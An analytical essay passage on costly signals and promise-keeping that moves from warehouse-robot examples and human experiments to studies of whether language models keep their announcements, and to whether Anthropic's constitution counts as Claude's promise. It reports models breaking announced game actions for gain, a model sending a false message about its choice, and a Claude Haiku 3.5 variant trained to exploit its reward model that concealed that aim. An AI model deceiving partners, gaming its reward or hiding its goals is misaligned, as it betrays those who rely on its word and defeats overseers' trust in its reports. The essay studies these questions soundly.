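Suppose announcing "dock" always clears the lane, which is worth 1 unit to the robot wherever it is going. If the robot uses the noisily rational rule with β = 1 to decide whether to make the announcement, it announces "dock" on 73 per cent of trips in either direction. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the driver learns nothing from the announcement about where the robot is going.

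Now the warehouse requires a deposit of 4 units with every announcement and returns it if the robot reaches the dock. A robot bound for the dock still announces 73 per cent of the time, because it expects to get the deposit back. A robot bound for the charger would now lose a net 3 units by making a false announcement, so it makes one on only 5 per cent of trips. The likelihood ratio is about 15, so an announcement raises the probability that the robot is going to the dock from 0.5 to 0.94.

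This is a costly signal, and such a signal is informative when it costs more to send falsely than truthfully. If the warehouse kept the 4 units every time, the signal would still be costly, but both kinds of robot would rarely announce, and the likelihood ratio would return to 1.

Actions are often credible evidence of intent even without a deposit, because an agent with a different goal has a reason to avoid them. For example, a step towards the charger makes a trip to the dock longer, so a robot bound for the dock has a reason not to take it. This helps explain why people tend to trust what an agent does over what it says. They should not do so where the routes to two goals overlap, because the agent can pretend to be heading for one goal with little or no detour on its way to the other.

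### Whether promises change conduct

People often keep promises when they could profit by breaking them and nobody would find out. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). In their game, player A could stop at 5 dollars for each player or let player B decide. B could then take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B got 10 dollars, and A got 12 dollars with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky.

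When the players could not communicate, 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, 67 per cent did, and players in role A were also more willing to let B decide. The messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs, so players who cared only about money would have ignored them. Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that people feel guilty about letting down someone who expects them to cooperate, and that a promise matters because it raises those expectations.

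Christoph Vanberg tested this explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of participants talked before playing a similar game, and Vanberg then gave some of the decision makers new partners. These decision makers could see whether their new partner had received a promise from someone else. The new partner did not know about the switch and so still expected the promised behaviour. If only expectations mattered, decision makers would have honoured someone else's promise as often as their own. But they cooperated about three quarters of the time when they had made a promise to their current partner, and only a little over half the time when someone else had made it.

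People seem to care about keeping their own word. In an experiment, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) found that promisers also respond to how strongly the other person expects them to follow through, so both motives probably matter.

A promise can change the behaviour it describes. A robot that only reports its planned route will drive the same way whether or not it reports it. But a person who promises to be at the dock at noon may go because they promised, even if they had no firm intention of going before. An observer who relied on records of that person's unannounced trips would then underestimate how often they keep their promises.

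### What language models say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model's answers might rank honesty above loyalty in general, but its advice in a detailed scenario might be to cover for a friend.

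The gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices in scenarios depends partly on how researchers ask. Many studies make a model choose between two options, which hides the difference between a firm preference and indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models give a neutral answer too. When they could be neutral only on the general questions, their stated preferences matched their forced choices in scenarios much better, because this filtered out weak preferences. When they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many models chose "depends" or "equal preference" so often that the correlation between their stated and scenario-based rankings fell to about zero or below.

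To illustrate the first effect, suppose a model has firm preferences on six pairs of values and none on the other four. If it has to choose every time, its answers to the general questions and the scenarios will agree on all six firm pairs and, by chance, on about two of the other four, which makes the agreement about 80 per cent. Leaving out the four neutral pairs raises this to 100 per cent, though the model has not changed.

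A model choosing in an imaginary scenario still does not have to live with the result, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one test, a model chose between a short and a long version of the same task and then completed the version it chose. Models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. A general habit of keeping answers brief would not explain that difference, although a model might have learned from human writing to avoid tedious work.

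All 20 models had similar preferences about which questions to answer and which occupational tasks to do. An observer can use these preferences as a reasonable prior for a new model of the same kind, much as records of other robots help predict how an unfamiliar one will behave. The study suggests that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the models' training objectives do not easily explain them. If so, a developer's description of what it trained a model to do will leave out some of the model's preferences.

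### Announcements that models did not make

Because a preference differs from a promise, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they have announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, they tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games. Each prompt gave the rules, the model's own public announcement and a summary of the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers covered every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players, asked each model five times, and used its most common answer.

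On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Shi and colleagues sorted these departures by who would gain if everyone else did as announced, and counted how often models made each kind when they had the opportunity:

| Effect of breaking the announcement | Rate when possible |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
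| The model does not gain and the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. A model that had "announced" it would stay at home could often go without making the bar less enjoyable for anyone, which is a departure of the first kind. In another game, players contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. A player who announces a contribution of five tokens and gives none gains at the others' expense.

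GPT-5-mini's overall rate of broken announcements, 66.7 per cent, is less alarming than it looks, because an agent that ignored its own announcements and always chose the action with the highest payoff would have almost exactly the same rate. Such an agent would break about half of its announcements in the three games with two options and about five in six in the three games with six options, which averages about 67 per cent if each game counts equally. Both sides of Burgess's inequality are equal for this agent, so it is neither honest nor dishonest by his test.

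Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the models' explanations in 20,428 cases of broken announcements. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the models more often pursued payoffs without reflection than deceived deliberately. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the conflict without mentioning it. It also told the model to maximise its outcome, which an obedient model could take as permission to ignore the announcement.

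The experimenters also made the announcements for the models, so that every model faced the same choices. They argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. Vanberg's experiment gives reason to doubt this, since people kept their own promises much more often than they honoured someone else's. Promise Theory's basic rule is that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another, so under that theory these models had made no promises.

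*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes a design that comes closer to a real promise. Its 18 models play two-player games with two options each, and a model writes its own message to the other player. In one example, a model that has chosen option A writes that it has decided on B. The study counts a mismatch between message and choice as deception only if it benefits the sender. This avoids counting careless errors as lies, unless they happen to benefit the sender.

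### Can a developer promise for its model?

Given the rule against promising for others, a user might reasonably wonder whether a document that an AI company publishes about its model commits the model to any promise. One example is *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training. It describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

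Under a strict reading of Promise Theory, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave is not a promise by Claude. Bergstra and Burgess break a promise that another agent will act in a certain way into a promise by the first agent about its own conduct and an "imposition", an attempt to get the second agent to cooperate. Anthropic can promise to train Claude on the document, test the result and publish what it finds. For Claude, the document is at most a proposal, and a proposal becomes an agent's promise only when that agent adopts it.

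But Bergstra and Burgess also let objects make promises on behalf of people. The coloured bands on a resistor promise a resistance of 500 ohms, give or take 5 per cent, and they see no need to argue about who made this promise or whether the resistor can think. If Claude is like a resistor, the constitution is its specification, and users can treat the constitution as Claude's promise by association. The comparison has some force because training helps to create the agent, whereas a finished agent could refuse a request. A modeller could also treat Anthropic and Claude as one larger agent, which can make promises about all its parts.

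The document might also count as Claude's commitment because Claude may repeat the document's principles when users ask. Claude is then declaring its own intention to someone who may rely on it, which is enough for a promise under Promise Theory. On Scanlon's account, the promiser must also give the assurance voluntarily. It is hard to say whether a model that learned this answer in training gives it voluntarily, though people also acquire many of their commitments through upbringing.

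The repeated statement may be weak evidence. If training leads every version of a model to endorse the document, including versions that will not follow it, the endorsement is no evidence that a given version will follow it (the likelihood ratio is 1). Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model, and it also learned to conceal that objective, so its own account of its aims would have been unreliable.

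The clearest reasons to regard the constitution as Anthropic's promise are that Anthropic, not Claude, can rewrite it, and that users would have to go to Anthropic for an explanation or a remedy if Claude failed to follow it. If a Claude model undermined human oversight, Anthropic might still have kept its promise to train the model against doing so. Users can still treat the document as a prediction about Claude. It has some advantages over an inference from behaviour, since it is available before Claude acts and covers situations that nobody has observed.

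Burgess's inequality suggests testing that prediction by training two otherwise identical models, one with the constitution and one without it, and comparing how often each behaves as the document describes. Outsiders usually cannot train the second model, but Anthropic could. A commitment by Anthropic to run the comparison and publish the results would concern only its own conduct.
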